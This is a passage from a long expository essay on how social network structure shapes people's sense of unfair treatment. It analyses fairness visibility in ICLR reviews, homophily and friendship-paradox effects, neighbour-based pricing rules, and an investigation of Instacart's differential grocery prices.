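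| Papers | Acceptable and accepted | Acceptable but rejected | Unacceptable but accepted | Unacceptable and rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a famous author | 94 | 12 | 13 | 153 | 39.3% |
| Without one | 495 | 105 | 85 | 1,255 | 29.9% |

The conference accepted 88.7% of the acceptable papers with a famous author and 82.5% of the other acceptable papers. Among unacceptable papers, the rates were 7.8% and 6.3%. Masrour and colleagues read this as a bias towards famous authors. The evidence is weaker than the overall gap in acceptance rates of 9.4 percentage points suggests, because famous authors' papers also had better ratings. If the conference had accepted every acceptable paper and no others, the gap would still have been about 8 percentage points. It accepted 107 papers with a famous author, and would have accepted about 98 if it had accepted them at the same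 rates as other acceptable and unacceptable papers. The ratings may themselves be biased, but a measure that treats them as merit can't detect that.

At radius 1, most papers with a famous author had a visibility score of 0 and most of the others had a score of 1, although one would expect the favoured group to have the higher visibility. The low scores came mainly from rejected papers that reviewers had rated as unacceptable, but that were linked to a similarly rated paper that the conference accepted.

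The expectations of the rejected papers explain the difference. Masrour and colleagues found that more than 40% of the rejected papers without a famous author had an expectation close to 0, compared with around 10% of those with one. Papers with famous authors tend to have more neighbours, so they are more likely to have at least one comparable neighbour that was accepted. Masrour and colleagues give the network's average degree as around 16, but that is the number of links per paper. Each link joins two papers, so if the total of 36,097 counts each link once, the average degree is about 33.

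When Masrour and colleagues widened the radius from 1 to 5, visibility fell in both groups. It fell faster among papers without a famous author, so the order reversed and papers with a famous author had higher visibility at larger radii. Comparing papers from ten leading universities with the rest gave a similar result. Visibility didn't fall all the way to the acceptance rates, because the network isn't connected and some rejected papers can't reach a comparable success at any radius.

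Masrour and colleagues propose widening the radius to fix what they call a pitfall of the measure, and they consider radius 2 enough to show the conference's bias. It's not obvious that the figures at radius 1 need fixing. They measure how many authors can point to a comparable success close to them, and they may be right for that purpose. Widening the radius gives no author new information about other people's papers. To find out which group had the higher acceptance rate, one can compare the two rates directly, without a network.

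### From a yes or no to degrees of unfairness

The ICLR study contains no data on how authors felt. Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization*, which reports an online experiment with 1,440 participants in groups of 24. In each group, nine randomly chosen people received a score of about 200 points and the other fifteen received about 20. Each participant could see the scores of eight others. The group then voted three times on a tax, whose proceeds everyone shared equally. At the end, participants rated how satisfied they were with their own score and how fair they thought the scores in the group were.

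In two of the six network arrangements, poor participants saw six rich people and two poor ones. These participants were the least satisfied of the poor and gave the lowest ratings for fairness, although they ended up relatively well off. In the segregated networks, poor participants saw only other poor people. They ended up the poorest but were satisfied. Tsvetkova and colleagues assigned what people saw, so this is good evidence that the people around us affect how fair an outcome seems. It's somewhat weaker because they planned the analysis of satisfaction and fairness as exploratory and didn't predict the result in advance.

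The experiment also shows a weakness of the threshold rule. In every arrangement except the segregated one, a poor participant saw at least two rich people, so her neighbours' average was at least about 65 points at the start, compared with her own 20. A tax below 100% narrows this gap but doesn't close it, so her score would be 0 in all five of these arrangements. But in the actual ratings, poor participants who saw two rich people were roughly indifferent, while those who saw six were dissatisfied. How far people are behind seems to matter, and so may the number of people ahead of them, as the California study of salaries also suggested.

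A graded version of the score exists for prices. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, consider a shop that charges each customer a different price for the same product. They take the difference Δ between a customer's price and the average price that her neighbours pay, and define her perception of unfairness as

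η = tanh(βΔ) if she pays more than the average, and η = tanh(αΔ) if she pays the same or less.

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 when Δ is 0, so a positive η means the customer feels overcharged and a negative η means she feels lucky. Since β is larger than α, overpaying counts for more than underpaying by the same amount. A customer without neighbours has an η of 0. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.2. A customer who pays one unit of money more than her neighbours then has an η of about 0.20, and one who pays a unit less has an η of about −0.10. In the model, the first customer's expected demand falls by 20% and the second's rises by 10%. Chen and colleagues assumed these sensitivities rather than measuring them, but the graded score avoids the sudden jump of the threshold rule, under which a customer who pays a cent too much feels as wronged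 as one who pays double.

Averages of the graded score can mislead, though. Chen and colleagues simulated a shop's prices on data from Pokec, a Slovak social network. A single price for everyone gives an average η of 0. Their pricing methods that use the network produced averages between −0.52 and −0.84, which they interpret as an improvement in how fairly customers feel treated. But suppose a customer pays 10 and has three friends who know only her and pay 5 each. With the same values of α and β, her η is about 0.76 and each friend's is about −0.46, so the average is about −0.16. By this measure, these prices are fairer than a single price for everyone, even though she pays twice as much as each of her friends.

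## How the shape of a network changes who feels treated unfairly

The threshold score depends on who knows whom as well as on what the decision-maker does. If G were friends with C as well as E, G would feel wronged too, even though the college's decisions would be the same. Such effects matter most when they affect one group more than another, because one group can then feel less fairly treated than the other even if the decision-maker treats them alike. The effects can come from how many neighbours people have, how well the best-connected people do, whether people keep to their own group, and whether a person's friends know one another.

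### How many neighbours people have

A rejected person feels wronged as soon as one neighbour of equal merit gets in. Suppose she has d such neighbours, and each has a probability q of acceptance, independently of the others. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − q)^d, so the probability that she has at least one accepted comparable neighbour is

1 − (1 − q)^d.

The number of comparable neighbours matters most where success is rare. In the ICLR data of Masrour and colleagues, the conference accepted 98 of the 1,506 papers that reviewers had rated as unacceptable, so q was about 0.065. By the formula, a rejected paper of this kind has a 29% chance of having at least one accepted comparable neighbour if it has 5 comparable neighbours, and a 74% chance if it has 20. Among acceptable papers q was 0.83, so just two comparable neighbours give a 97% chance.

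Having more neighbours doesn't raise the expectation itself on average, although Masrour and colleagues suggest it does. If every neighbour has a 6.5% chance of acceptance, the long-run average is 6.5% whether someone has 5 neighbours or 20. More neighbours do raise the chance that the average is above zero, which is all that matters under the threshold rule for a rejected paper. A score proportional to how far someone is behind her neighbours would be the same, on average, for 5 neighbours as for 20. How real the effect is depends on whether one accepted friend in twenty upsets people as much as one in five.

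The formula also assumes that neighbours succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for papers that share authors. If successes cluster, some rejected papers have several accepted neighbours and others have none, so the chance that a rejected paper has at least one accepted neighbour is lower than the formula gives.

Two groups can feel differently about an even-handed decision if their members have different numbers of neighbours. Suppose a lottery accepts 30% of each of two equally qualified groups. Members of the first group have 2 neighbours each, and members of the second have 10. Of those rejected, 49% in the first group have no accepted neighbour, compared with about 3% in the second. Fairness visibility is therefore 64% in the first group and 32% in the second, although demographic parity holds.

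### How well the best-connected people do

Someone with fifty friends appears in fifty neighbourhoods, and someone with one friend appears in one. Imagine a list of everything that anybody in the network sees, with one entry for each person's view of each neighbour. The outcome of person j appears on it d(j) times, where d(j) is j's degree. The average entry is therefore an average of outcomes weighted by degree, and Charpentier shows that it equals

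average outcome + Cov(d, h) / average degree.

Here Cov(d, h) is the covariance of degree and outcome, which is the average of d(j) × h(j) minus the average degree times the average outcome. It is positive when accepted people tend to have more links than others, which makes acceptance look more common than it is.

The effect is easy to see in a star, a network in which one person in the centre knows four others who don't know each other. If only the centre is accepted, the true acceptance rate is 0.2. The list has eight entries. Four record the centre's acceptance, as seen by each of the others, and four record the others' rejections, as seen by the centre, so the average entry is 0.5. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.48, the average degree is 1.6, and 0.2 + 0.48/1.6 = 0.5. All four rejected people feel wronged. If one of the outer four is accepted instead, the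 average entry falls to 1/8 and only the centre feels wronged.

The college's choice among the seven applicants happened to keep resentment down in this way. B, C and F have five links in total, which is fewer than average, so accepted people make up only 5 of the 14 entries on the list, or 36%, although the college accepted 43% of the applicants. If it had chosen A, D and E instead, the share would have been 57%, and all four rejected applicants would have felt wronged, rather than two.

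If the outcome is the number of friends someone has, the identity becomes the friendship paradox, which the sociologist Scott Feld described in 1991. The covariance of degree with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so people's friends have more friends on average than people do, unless everyone has the same number. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, point out that a star network is the extreme case. The paradox extends to other attributes only if they correlate positively with degree. Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2024), in *A comprehensive generalization of the Friendship Paradox to weights and attributes*, found that it fails about half the time when attributes are assigned at random. A lottery would therefore be as likely to make success look rarer as to make it look more common.

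The average over entries on the list differs from the average of what each person sees, because people with many friends contribute more entries. Charpentier's 2025 preprint equates the two, an error that the later version avoids. In the star with an accepted centre, four people see a neighbourhood average of 1 and the centre sees 0, so the average over people is 0.8, while the average over entries is 0.5. *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* (2020) shows that the average over people exceeds the true rate exactly when people's outcomes are positively correlated with κ, the sum of 1/d over a person's neighbours, where d is each neighbour's own degree. κ is high for someone whose friends have few other friends, because she then makes up a large part of what each of them sees.

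Usually κ rises with degree, but *Node-based Generalized Friendship Paradox fails* (2021) shows that an attribute can be positively correlated with degree and still fail the condition. Suppose Ann, Bea, Cem and Dan all know one another, Dan also knows Eve, and only Ann gets a loan. Ann has three friends, slightly more than the average of 2.8, so she makes up 3 of the 14 entries in everyone's lists of friends, or 21%, above the true success rate of 20%. But Bea and Cem each see one success among three friends, Dan sees one among four, and Ann and Eve see none, so the average success rate people see is 18%, below the true rate.

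### Whether people allow for what they can't see

A rejected applicant can resent her friends' success without drawing any conclusion about other applicants. If she then concludes that most people got in, she is treating her friends as typical, a mistake we might expect her to avoid.

In *The friendship paradox*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026) tested whether people correct for this. They placed 320 participants in networks of 20, with one to four links each, and showed everyone a map of the network. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose a number from 0 to 30. They earned most by choosing the midpoint between the average choice of everyone else and a personal target, which was 0 for people with one link and rose by 10 with each further link. People with more links therefore had reason to choose higher numbers. Half the participants saw the previous choices of all 19 others, and half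 saw only those of their neighbours.

Participants who saw only their neighbours chose higher numbers than those who saw everyone. In the first ten rounds, the averages were 8.7 and 7.5 for participants with one link, and 23.1 and 21.3 for those with four. The choices of participants who saw only their neighbours were only 0.12 below the best response to their neighbours' average, but 1.09 above the best response to the average of the whole network. They behaved as if their neighbours were representative of the network, and it cost them money. Moving half of them to another position for ten rounds made little or no lasting difference.

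Charness and colleagues randomly assigned both the positions and what people saw, so their experiment is good evidence that people fail to correct the bias, at least in networks of this kind. In an earlier experiment with a symmetric network of nine, they found little sign of the bias when participants knew the structure. Real networks are larger, and nobody knows their full structure. A study they cite found that 98% of people on Twitter have fewer followers than the people they follow. The later experiment did not ask anyone about fairness, so it supports only the claim that people infer "most people got in" from "my friends got in".

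### Groups that keep to themselves

Homophily changes whose outcomes people see. Charpentier models it with two groups. Two people are linked with probability p(1 + ρ) if they belong to the same group and p(1 − ρ) if they don't. The homophily index ρ (unrelated to the ρ in Ho and Su's formula) is 0 when groups make no difference to friendships and 1 when nobody has a friend in the other group. If the groups are the same size, then on average a share (1 + ρ)/2 of a person's neighbours belong to her own group.

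Suppose that everyone in group A has a 60% chance of acceptance and everyone in group B has a 40% chance. Without homophily, the average chance among neighbours is 50% for both groups, so members of A are 10 points ahead of their neighbours and members of B are 10 points behind, a difference of 20 points. At ρ = 0.5, three-quarters of people's neighbours are from their own group. The neighbours' average is then 55% for members of A and 45% for members of B, and the difference falls to 10 points. When the groups are completely separate, everyone has the same chance as their neighbours and the difference is 0.

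Charpentier's derivation gives the same pattern for groups of any size, as long as ρ is small. It makes the gap in fairness visibility proportional to

(μ_A − μ_B) × (1 − 4ρπ_Aπ_B),

where μ_A and μ_B are the groups' average chances and π_A and π_B are their shares of the population. The second factor shrinks as ρ grows. Yet Charpentier states the result as the opposite, that homophily amplifies the perceived gap in proportion to ρ, even under demographic parity. Under parity μ_A equals μ_B, so the whole expression is 0, as Charpentier concedes in a remark. If there is still a gap, it has to come from something else, such as differences in degree.

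Homophily can produce such differences when the groups are of unequal size. In a population that is 90% majority and 10% minority, majority members have many potential friends in their own group and minority members have few. If everyone would have 10 neighbours without homophily, the model gives majority members about 14 and minority members about 6 at ρ = 0.5. If a lottery then accepts 10% of each group, the degree formula implies that 77% of rejected majority members have an accepted neighbour, compared with 47% of rejected minority members. Visibility is therefore about 31% in the majority and 58% in the minority. Homophily causes this perceived gap under exact parity, but only by changing how many people each person knows. It also makes the majority feel worse treated, which most readers of the claim probably wouldn't expect.

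Charpentier also ran a simulation with 400 people in two equal groups. Each person's chance of acceptance combined a group component (weighted 70%, averaging 2/3 in one group and 1/3 in the other), a component that rose with degree (weighted 30%), and some noise. The preprint reports that the perceived gap rose almost linearly with homophily while the actual gap stayed close to zero. But these settings produce an actual gap of about 23 percentage points, so the simulation can't test whether homophily creates a perceived gap under parity. The later version acknowledges that parity was not imposed, and adds that the perceived gap may fall again at high homophily, once people have few neighbours in the other group to compare themselves with. Even the initial rise is hard to reconcile with the derivation, in which the perceived gap between equal groups shrinks from the start as homophily rises.

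Homophily can even reverse the gap if people compare results rather than chances. The table assumes two groups of equal size and merit, five neighbours for each person, and a decision-maker who accepts 20% of the favoured group and 5% of the other.

| Neighbours from own group | Visibility in the favoured group | Visibility in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 54% |
| 75% | 53% | 65% |
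| 100% | 46% | 79% |

The favoured group feels slightly better treated when friendships are mixed. When the groups are completely separated, the other group feels much better treated despite having only a quarter of the chance of success, because most of its rejected members know nobody who got in. The poor participants in Tsvetkova and colleagues' segregated networks, who ended up poorest but satisfied, were in a similar position.

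Who feels treated unfairly also depends on whether people befriend others of similar ability or similar background. *Mobile but Miserable* (Allmis, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) models a society in which income depends on ability and on parents' background, and people suffer when they fall behind their friends. As social mobility rises, income depends more on ability and less on background, so income gaps narrow between friends of similar ability and widen between friends of similar background. In the model, more mobility improves welfare when mobility is low but reduces it when mobility is high. Mixing people from different backgrounds improves welfare when mobility is high, because it brings together people of similar ability, who then earn similar amounts. When mobility is low, mixing reduces welfare, because it gives poor people friends who are richer only because of their parents' background.

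Allmis and colleagues find some support for this in data on US counties. The correlation between mobility and well-being is 0.27 among the least mobile third of counties and −0.08 among the most mobile third. These correlations are weak, and counties differ in many other ways, but the model's central point doesn't depend on them. Homophily reduces painful comparisons when it connects people with similar outcomes, but the same friendships can cause resentment if society starts distributing outcomes differently.

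### Neighbours who know one another

In many networks, two friends of the same person are often friends themselves, a tendency called clustering. Their neighbourhoods then overlap, so they see many of the same outcomes. Charpentier argues that clustering therefore makes people's perceptions more alike, if everyone keeps the same number of neighbours.

The later version of the paper proves a narrower result about neighbourhood averages. The assumption is that a change in the network turns each person's average into a mixture of the old averages, where the weights in each mixture add up to 1 and each old average also has a total weight of 1 across all the mixtures. The mean of the averages then stays the same, and their variance can't increase, because mixing numbers pulls them towards the middle. The proof is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and nothing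 guarantees that adding clustering to a network mixes the averages in this way.

A small example shows how it can fail. Six people sit in a ring, each linked to the person on either side, and three who sit next to each other are accepted. No two neighbours of the same person are linked, so there is no clustering. Going round the ring from the first accepted person, the neighbourhood averages are 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1/2. If the three accepted people instead form one triangle and the three rejected people form another, everyone still has two neighbours and clustering is as high as it can be, but the averages become 1 for the accepted and 0 for the rejected. The variance of the averages triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

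Clustering made the averages vary more here because it grouped people by outcome. If each triangle had contained both accepted and rejected people, the averages would have varied less. In real networks, clusters often form around a shared workplace, school or background, so it can be hard to separate the effects of clustering and homophily. More varied averages also needn't mean more resentment, since two of the three rejected people feel wronged in the ring and none do in the triangles.

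### How unequal a society looks

The same mechanisms also appear in research on beliefs about inequality. In surveys, most people, rich or poor, place themselves near the middle of the income distribution, and most underestimate how unequal incomes are. Schulz, Mayerhoffer and Gebhard (2022), in *A Network-Based Explanation of Inequality Perceptions*, asked whether homophily could produce these errors in people who reason correctly from what they see.

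In one simulation, 1,000 people had incomes with a Gini coefficient of about 0.5. Each person picked five contacts and was more likely to pick people with similar incomes. When the strength of this preference, called homophily, was set to 4, someone whose income differed from hers by an amount equal to the average income was only about 2% as likely to be picked as someone with the same income. Each person then calculated the Gini coefficient of her own circle and judged her rank by counting how many of her contacts earned more and how many earned less.

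In the model, people who picked contacts at random estimated inequality correctly on average. When people preferred contacts with similar incomes (homophily), nearly everyone underestimated inequality, and the rich did so most. Most people also placed themselves near the middle, since they had some contacts just above them and some just below. Surveys in 32 OECD countries imply perceived Gini coefficients between 0.13 and 0.25, and the model reproduces this range with homophily strengths from about 4 to 14. The model also suggests why people hardly notice when inequality grows. Larger income differences make them choose their contacts more selectively, so their own circles change little.

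Schulz and colleagues present this as only a possible explanation. They adjusted the strength of homophily until the model matched the surveys, and they knew of no data set that recorded both people's closest ties and their incomes. One result also depends on people judging similarity by absolute differences in income. If they use percentage differences instead, the rich no longer underestimate inequality more than the poor do.

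There is some more direct evidence that people's circles influence what they believe about their country. Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017), in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, attribute people's misperceptions to homophily and to how small a minority is. However, *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) finds that a model in which information travels through the network predicts these beliefs better than people's immediate circles do. People seem to learn from beyond their own friends, which is a reason not to rely on radius 1 alone.

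Mamunuru and colleagues (2025), cited by Charness and colleagues, show that a network's structure can exaggerate perceived inequality as well as reduce it. In the computer model that Tsvetkova and colleagues built before their experiment, having one rich contact made wealth look very unequal, but having several made it look more equal again.

The starting scores in their experiment show why. The Gini coefficient for the whole group was about 0.48. For a poor participant who saw one rich person and seven poor ones, the coefficient within her circle, counting herself, would be 0.44. If she saw six rich people and two poor ones, it would be only 0.29, because most of the circle is equally rich. Yet the poor participants in these more equal circles, who were near the bottom of them, were the least content, and many voted for a tax of 100%.

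## What fairness between neighbours implies for the whole network

Since the shape of a network affects how many people feel wronged, a decision-maker might try to bring that number down to zero by making sure that everyone does at least as well as their average neighbour. Although this aim only compares neighbours, in a connected network it means that everyone must get the same outcome, however far apart they are. This holds provided that outcomes lie on a single scale that everyone values alike, such as money or a chance of admission. People with different tastes can each prefer their own share of a good, so the argument below doesn't cover them.

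### Why everyone must receive the same

Let x(i) be the outcome of person i, and suppose that everyone in a connected network with two-way links passes the test:

x(i) ≥ the average of x(j) over i's neighbours j.

Some person has the lowest outcome in the network, m. Under the test, her neighbours' average outcome is at most m. None of them has less than m, so each must have exactly m. The same argument applies to their neighbours, and so on. In a connected network it reaches everyone, so everyone has m.

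The proof applies the test only to people with the lowest outcome. So whenever outcomes in a connected network are unequal, at least one of the worst-off people has an outcome below her neighbours' average, even if nobody else does. The proof doesn't determine the value of m, so a lender passes the test whether it accepts everybody or refuses everybody.

The college in the example has three places for seven equally qualified applicants, whose network is connected. It can leave nobody feeling wronged only by accepting all seven or none. With a yes-or-no decision like this, if some applicants get in and others don't, at least one link joins an accepted applicant to a rejected one, who feels wronged.

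With three places, the college must leave at least one person feeling wronged. It can keep the number to one by accepting A, B and C, who are all friends with one another, because D is then the only rejected applicant with an accepted friend. The choice that causes the least resentment therefore gives every place to one circle of friends, which would look like favouritism to anyone who saw the whole list.

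If the applicants compare their chances instead of their results, the college can pass the test by drawing lots. Each applicant then has a 3/7 chance of a place, and the proof shows that no other way of distributing the chances for the three places would pass.

Masrour and colleagues count only neighbours of equal merit, so in their version the argument applies only along links between such people. A college can then accept everyone who merits a place and reject everyone else. It can also treat two applicants of equal merit differently if every path between them goes through someone of different merit.

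### Separate components and one-way links

The proof requires a path between any two people. If A and D stopped being friends, the network would split into two components, with A, B and C in one and D, E, F and G in the other. The college could then accept A, B and C and reject the rest, and everyone would pass the test. The end of that friendship would remove the last complaint, even though the applicants' qualifications and the college's decision would be the same as before.

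The proof also relies on links running both ways. *Envy-Free Allocations Respecting Social Networks* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2020) studies networks where links can run one way. In its model, an authority hands out items, and nobody may envy anyone they can see. If everyone values the items alike, a person who gets nothing can see only people who also get nothing. Those people can likewise see only people who get nothing, so everyone the first person can reach by following links gets nothing. People who can all reach one another must receive equal value.

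In a strict hierarchy, however, the links never lead back to where they started, so there is always someone whom nobody sees. Bredereck and colleagues show that the authority can give this person everything without causing envy, because she has no one to envy and the others see only people who also have nothing. Bredereck and colleagues concede that this might be a flaw in the model, but suggest that people who get nothing may still be comfortable if they trust the authority.

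A similar outcome is possible if some of the seven applicants keep their results secret. Suppose B, F and G hear their friends' results but don't share their own. The college can then accept these three, and no rejected applicant will learn that a friend was accepted.

One-way links also make comparing people with their neighbours' average a more lenient test than comparing them with each neighbour separately. Suppose Ann and Bea know each other's bonus, Ann also knows Cem's, and Cem knows nobody's. Ann gets 10, Bea gets 15 and Cem gets 0. Ann gets more than the average she sees, 7.5, and Bea gets more than Ann, so everyone passes the average test. But Ann gets less than Bea and may well envy her. This can't happen in a connected network with two-way links, because only equal outcomes pass either test there.

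### How small gaps add up

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and people may overlook small differences, so suppose the test allows a tolerance ε. What the test implies for the whole network depends greatly on whether the tolerance applies to each pair of neighbours or to the neighbours' average.

If the decisions for two linked people may differ by at most ε, the decisions for people k links apart may differ by at most kε, since each link adds at most ε. This is the same as the individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues, with the distance between two people set to ε times the number of links between them. In a similarity graph that links people who differ by less than some threshold, differences can also add up from link to link, so the people at the two ends of a long chain may not be alike at all.

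Now suppose instead that each person may fall at most ε below her neighbours' average. Number the people along a chain 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give person k an outcome of εk². The average of her two neighbours is

ε[(k − 1)² + (k + 1)²]/2 = ε(k² + 1),

which is exactly ε more than she has, so she passes. Person 0 has 0 and her only neighbour has ε, so she passes too. The person at the far end is ahead of her only neighbour. The gap between the ends therefore grows with the square of the chain's length.

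The table compares the largest gaps that the two rules allow along a chain of ten links with ε = 0.01. The outcomes could be chances of getting a loan.

| Person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for each pair | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Tolerance for the average | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 |

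Under the average rule, one end of the chain is certain to be refused and the other is certain to get a loan, yet nobody is more than one percentage point behind her neighbours' average. Person 9 is 19 points behind person 10 but 17 points ahead of person 8, so she is only one point behind their average. In general, the first step along the chain can be at most ε, and each later step can be at most 2ε larger than the one before. The largest possible steps are therefore ε, 3ε, 5ε and so on. Since the first k odd numbers add up to k², the gap between the ends of a chain with k steps can be at most k²ε.

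When people have many friends, a tolerance that sounds strict can permit almost any inequality, because one exceptional friend barely changes the average. For example, a woman might have 50 friends who don't know one another. One friend is certain to get a loan, the other 49 have no chance, and she has a chance of 1%. Her friends' average is 2%, so she is one percentage point behind it, and the 49 are one point behind her. Everyone passes with ε = 0.01, although one of her friends has a chance 99 points better than hers.

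### Charging friends different prices

Economists and computer scientists have studied the pairwise rule mainly for prices. A seller can earn more by charging each customer what she is willing to pay, but customers resent paying more than their friends. Alon, Mansour and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Differential Pricing with inequity aversion in social networks*, recall that Amazon faced a severe backlash when it offered new customers better deals than their friends who were already loyal customers. In their model, a seller may charge each customer a different price, but the prices for two linked customers may differ by at most a set amount.

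For example, suppose one of two friends would pay up to 10 for a product and the other up to 6. With no limit on how much their prices differ, the seller earns 16. If the prices may differ by at most 2, the seller can charge 8 and 6 and earn 14. If they must be equal, the best price is 6, which earns 12.

Alon and colleagues' main result is that a computer can efficiently find the best prices for any network, and for any relation between a customer's price and what the seller earns from her. They first let each customer have a mixture of prices, which turns the task into a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. They then charge each customer the lowest price in her mixture. They prove that these lowest prices stay within the limits and earn the seller as much as the best mixture.

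They also show that in well-connected networks the limits force nearly everyone's price close to a single value. They call a network an expander if any group containing at most half the customers has noticeably more neighbours than members. Suppose that linked customers' prices may differ by at most one dollar, and that every such group has at least 1.5 times as many neighbours as members. If more than 5% of customers paid over six dollars less than the median price, we could start with those customers and repeatedly add the group's neighbours. The group would grow by at least half at each step and would include more than half of all customers within six steps. But everyone in it would still pay less than the median, which is impossible. The same argument works for high prices, so at least 90% of customers pay within six dollars of the median, regardless of the network's size.

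Chen and colleagues summarise this work as showing that limiting price differences between neighbours leads to nearly uniform prices in most networks. That summary is reasonable for random networks, which are usually expanders, but prices can still be very different at the two ends of a long chain of customers.

Even on a chain, being free to vary prices may not earn the seller much more. Alon and colleagues consider customers whose willingness to pay is random, anywhere between 0 and 1. The best single price is 0.5, which half the customers accept, so the seller earns 0.25 per customer on average. A seller who knew what each customer would pay and faced no limits on prices would earn 0.5. But if neighbours' prices may differ by at most ε, even a seller with this knowledge earns at most 0.25 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as ε does, on any connected network. Prices can change a lot over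 the length of a chain, but neighbours may be willing to pay very different amounts while their prices must stay close. The result depends on neighbours being no more alike than strangers. If neighbours had similar incomes, gradual changes in price would probably earn the seller more.

If the seller can leave some customers out, prices can differ across a connected network even when neighbours must pay exactly the same price. Suppose seven customers stand in a row and would pay at most 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Charging everyone 2 earns 6, and charging everyone 1 earns 7. But if the seller makes no offer to the third and sixth customers, it can charge 1 to the fourth and fifth and 2 to the first, second and seventh, which earns 8. Leaving those two customers out splits the others into groups with no links between them, and the equality proof doesn't cover separate components.

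Alon and colleagues calculate the gain from excluding some customers in a long row, where each is equally likely to be willing to pay 1 or 2. Any single price earns 1 per customer on average, while the best exclusions raise this to 7/6. But finding the best customers to exclude is computationally hard in general, and no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Amanatidis, Markakis and Sornat (2016), in *Inequity Aversion Pricing over Social Networks*, prove that finding the best prices remains hard when each customer buys at any price up to a fixed amount, even if neighbours' prices may differ by almost as much as the highest price. They also show how much a seller can lose by charging everyone the same, which always respects the limits on price differences between neighbours. If the possible prices are 1 and 2, the best single price earns at least two-thirds of what the best prices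 with exclusions would earn. If they run from 1 to 100, it is guaranteed to earn only about 19% as much. The journal version (Amanatidis, Fulla and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient exact method for two possible prices and proves that the problem is already hard with three.

The later version also gives a less favourable interpretation of a customer without an offer. She may have received one, found it too high compared with her friends' prices, and refused to buy, and the seller has accepted losing the sale. In that case, the prices satisfy the rule only because it doesn't apply to customers who were offended by their price and refused to buy.

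Some models use other rules. Flammini, Mauro and Tonelli use a graph of what buyers know about one another, and according to Amanatidis and colleagues, the rule in that model forbids charging a buyer more than any of her neighbours. The links can run one way, so a customer whose price nobody sees could still get a discount. In the model of Chen and colleagues, customers compare their price with their neighbours' average. The equality proof applies here too, and starting it from the customer who pays most shows that, unless everyone in a connected network pays the same, at least one customer pays more than her neighbours' average. This is true even if the average perception of unfairness across all customers looks favourable.

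A single price isn't better for everyone, either. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (2026) compares it with personalised prices in a model of competing platforms. To a first approximation, a single price removes the differences between customers' prices without changing the average. Where the platforms would have charged well-connected customers more, a single price helps those customers, while customers with few connections lose their lower prices.

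### The same groceries at different prices

All these models assume that customers can find out what their neighbours pay. Online shoppers usually can't, because each sees prices on her own screen. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a report produced with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, describes an attempt to compare what different shoppers are charged on Instacart, a large American grocery delivery platform. In 2022 Instacart bought a company whose software tests how shoppers respond to different prices. Instacart told retailers on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

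In September 2025 the investigators ran five tests with 437 volunteers at Safeway and Target stores. In each test, the volunteers simultaneously put the same 18 to 20 items from one store into their Instacart baskets and sent in screenshots of the prices. The investigators could use 193 submissions. Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. Among these items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

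Many volunteers saw exactly the same prices as some of the others. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all the volunteers fell into seven such groups, whose totals for the same basket ranged from $81.24 to $86.78. The investigators estimate that differences of this size could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. The family would have to be in an expensive group every time, and the tests don't show that anyone was.

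Fourteen of the volunteers took the test together in a conference room, and their results looked no different from those of people shopping from home, so the shoppers' location doesn't explain the gaps. The investigators also found no meaningful link between the gaps and age, race, gender or income, but they could have missed a small one because they tested 193 volunteers who were not representative of the country.

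Instacart replied that it assigned customers to prices at random, without using personal data, and showed most customers the standard price. WAFB's *Instacart’s AI-enabled pricing experiments may be inflating your grocery bill* (2025) quotes a Consumer Reports journalist as saying that every volunteer was part of an experiment. Both statements may be true, since a shopper can see the standard price for most items and a test price for a few. If the assignment was random, every shopper had the same chance of each price, and the tests treated people equally in the same sense as a college that draws lots, although the shoppers still paid different amounts.

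How many volunteers had reason to feel overcharged depends on what their totals are compared with. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, the totals for one basket ranged from $84.43 to $90.47. About a third of the volunteers saw a total above the average of about $86, but everyone who saw more than $84.43 did worse than the luckiest shopper.

At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw a price of $4.89 for a box of crackers, 22% saw $4.69, 8% saw $4.31 and 8% saw $3.99. Two shoppers picked at random would have seen different prices about 55% of the time, so two friends who made the same comparison would have had a fair chance of noticing. But friends rarely buy the same box from the same store at the same moment, and if they shop on different days they can't tell whether the price depends on the day or on the customer. The investigators had to bring strangers together at a fixed time, so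 that for an hour almost everyone could compare prices with everyone else. This made the network close to a complete graph, in which prices pass the neighbour test only if everyone sees the same one.

Instacart told the investigators that its tests with Target's prices had already ended. On 22 December 2025 it announced that it was ending the programme that could show two shoppers different prices for the same item (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). The investigators have since presented their method to a United Nations working group on consumer protection in online trade (Gardner and Gedye, slides, 2026).

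Legislators have mostly focused on the use of personal data. A New York law requires many companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Groundwork Collaborative points out that the notice doesn't show whether the data raised or lowered the price. It also doesn't show what anyone else pays. If Instacart did assign prices at random, its tests probably wouldn't have required a notice.

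## Envy between neighbours when the good can be divided

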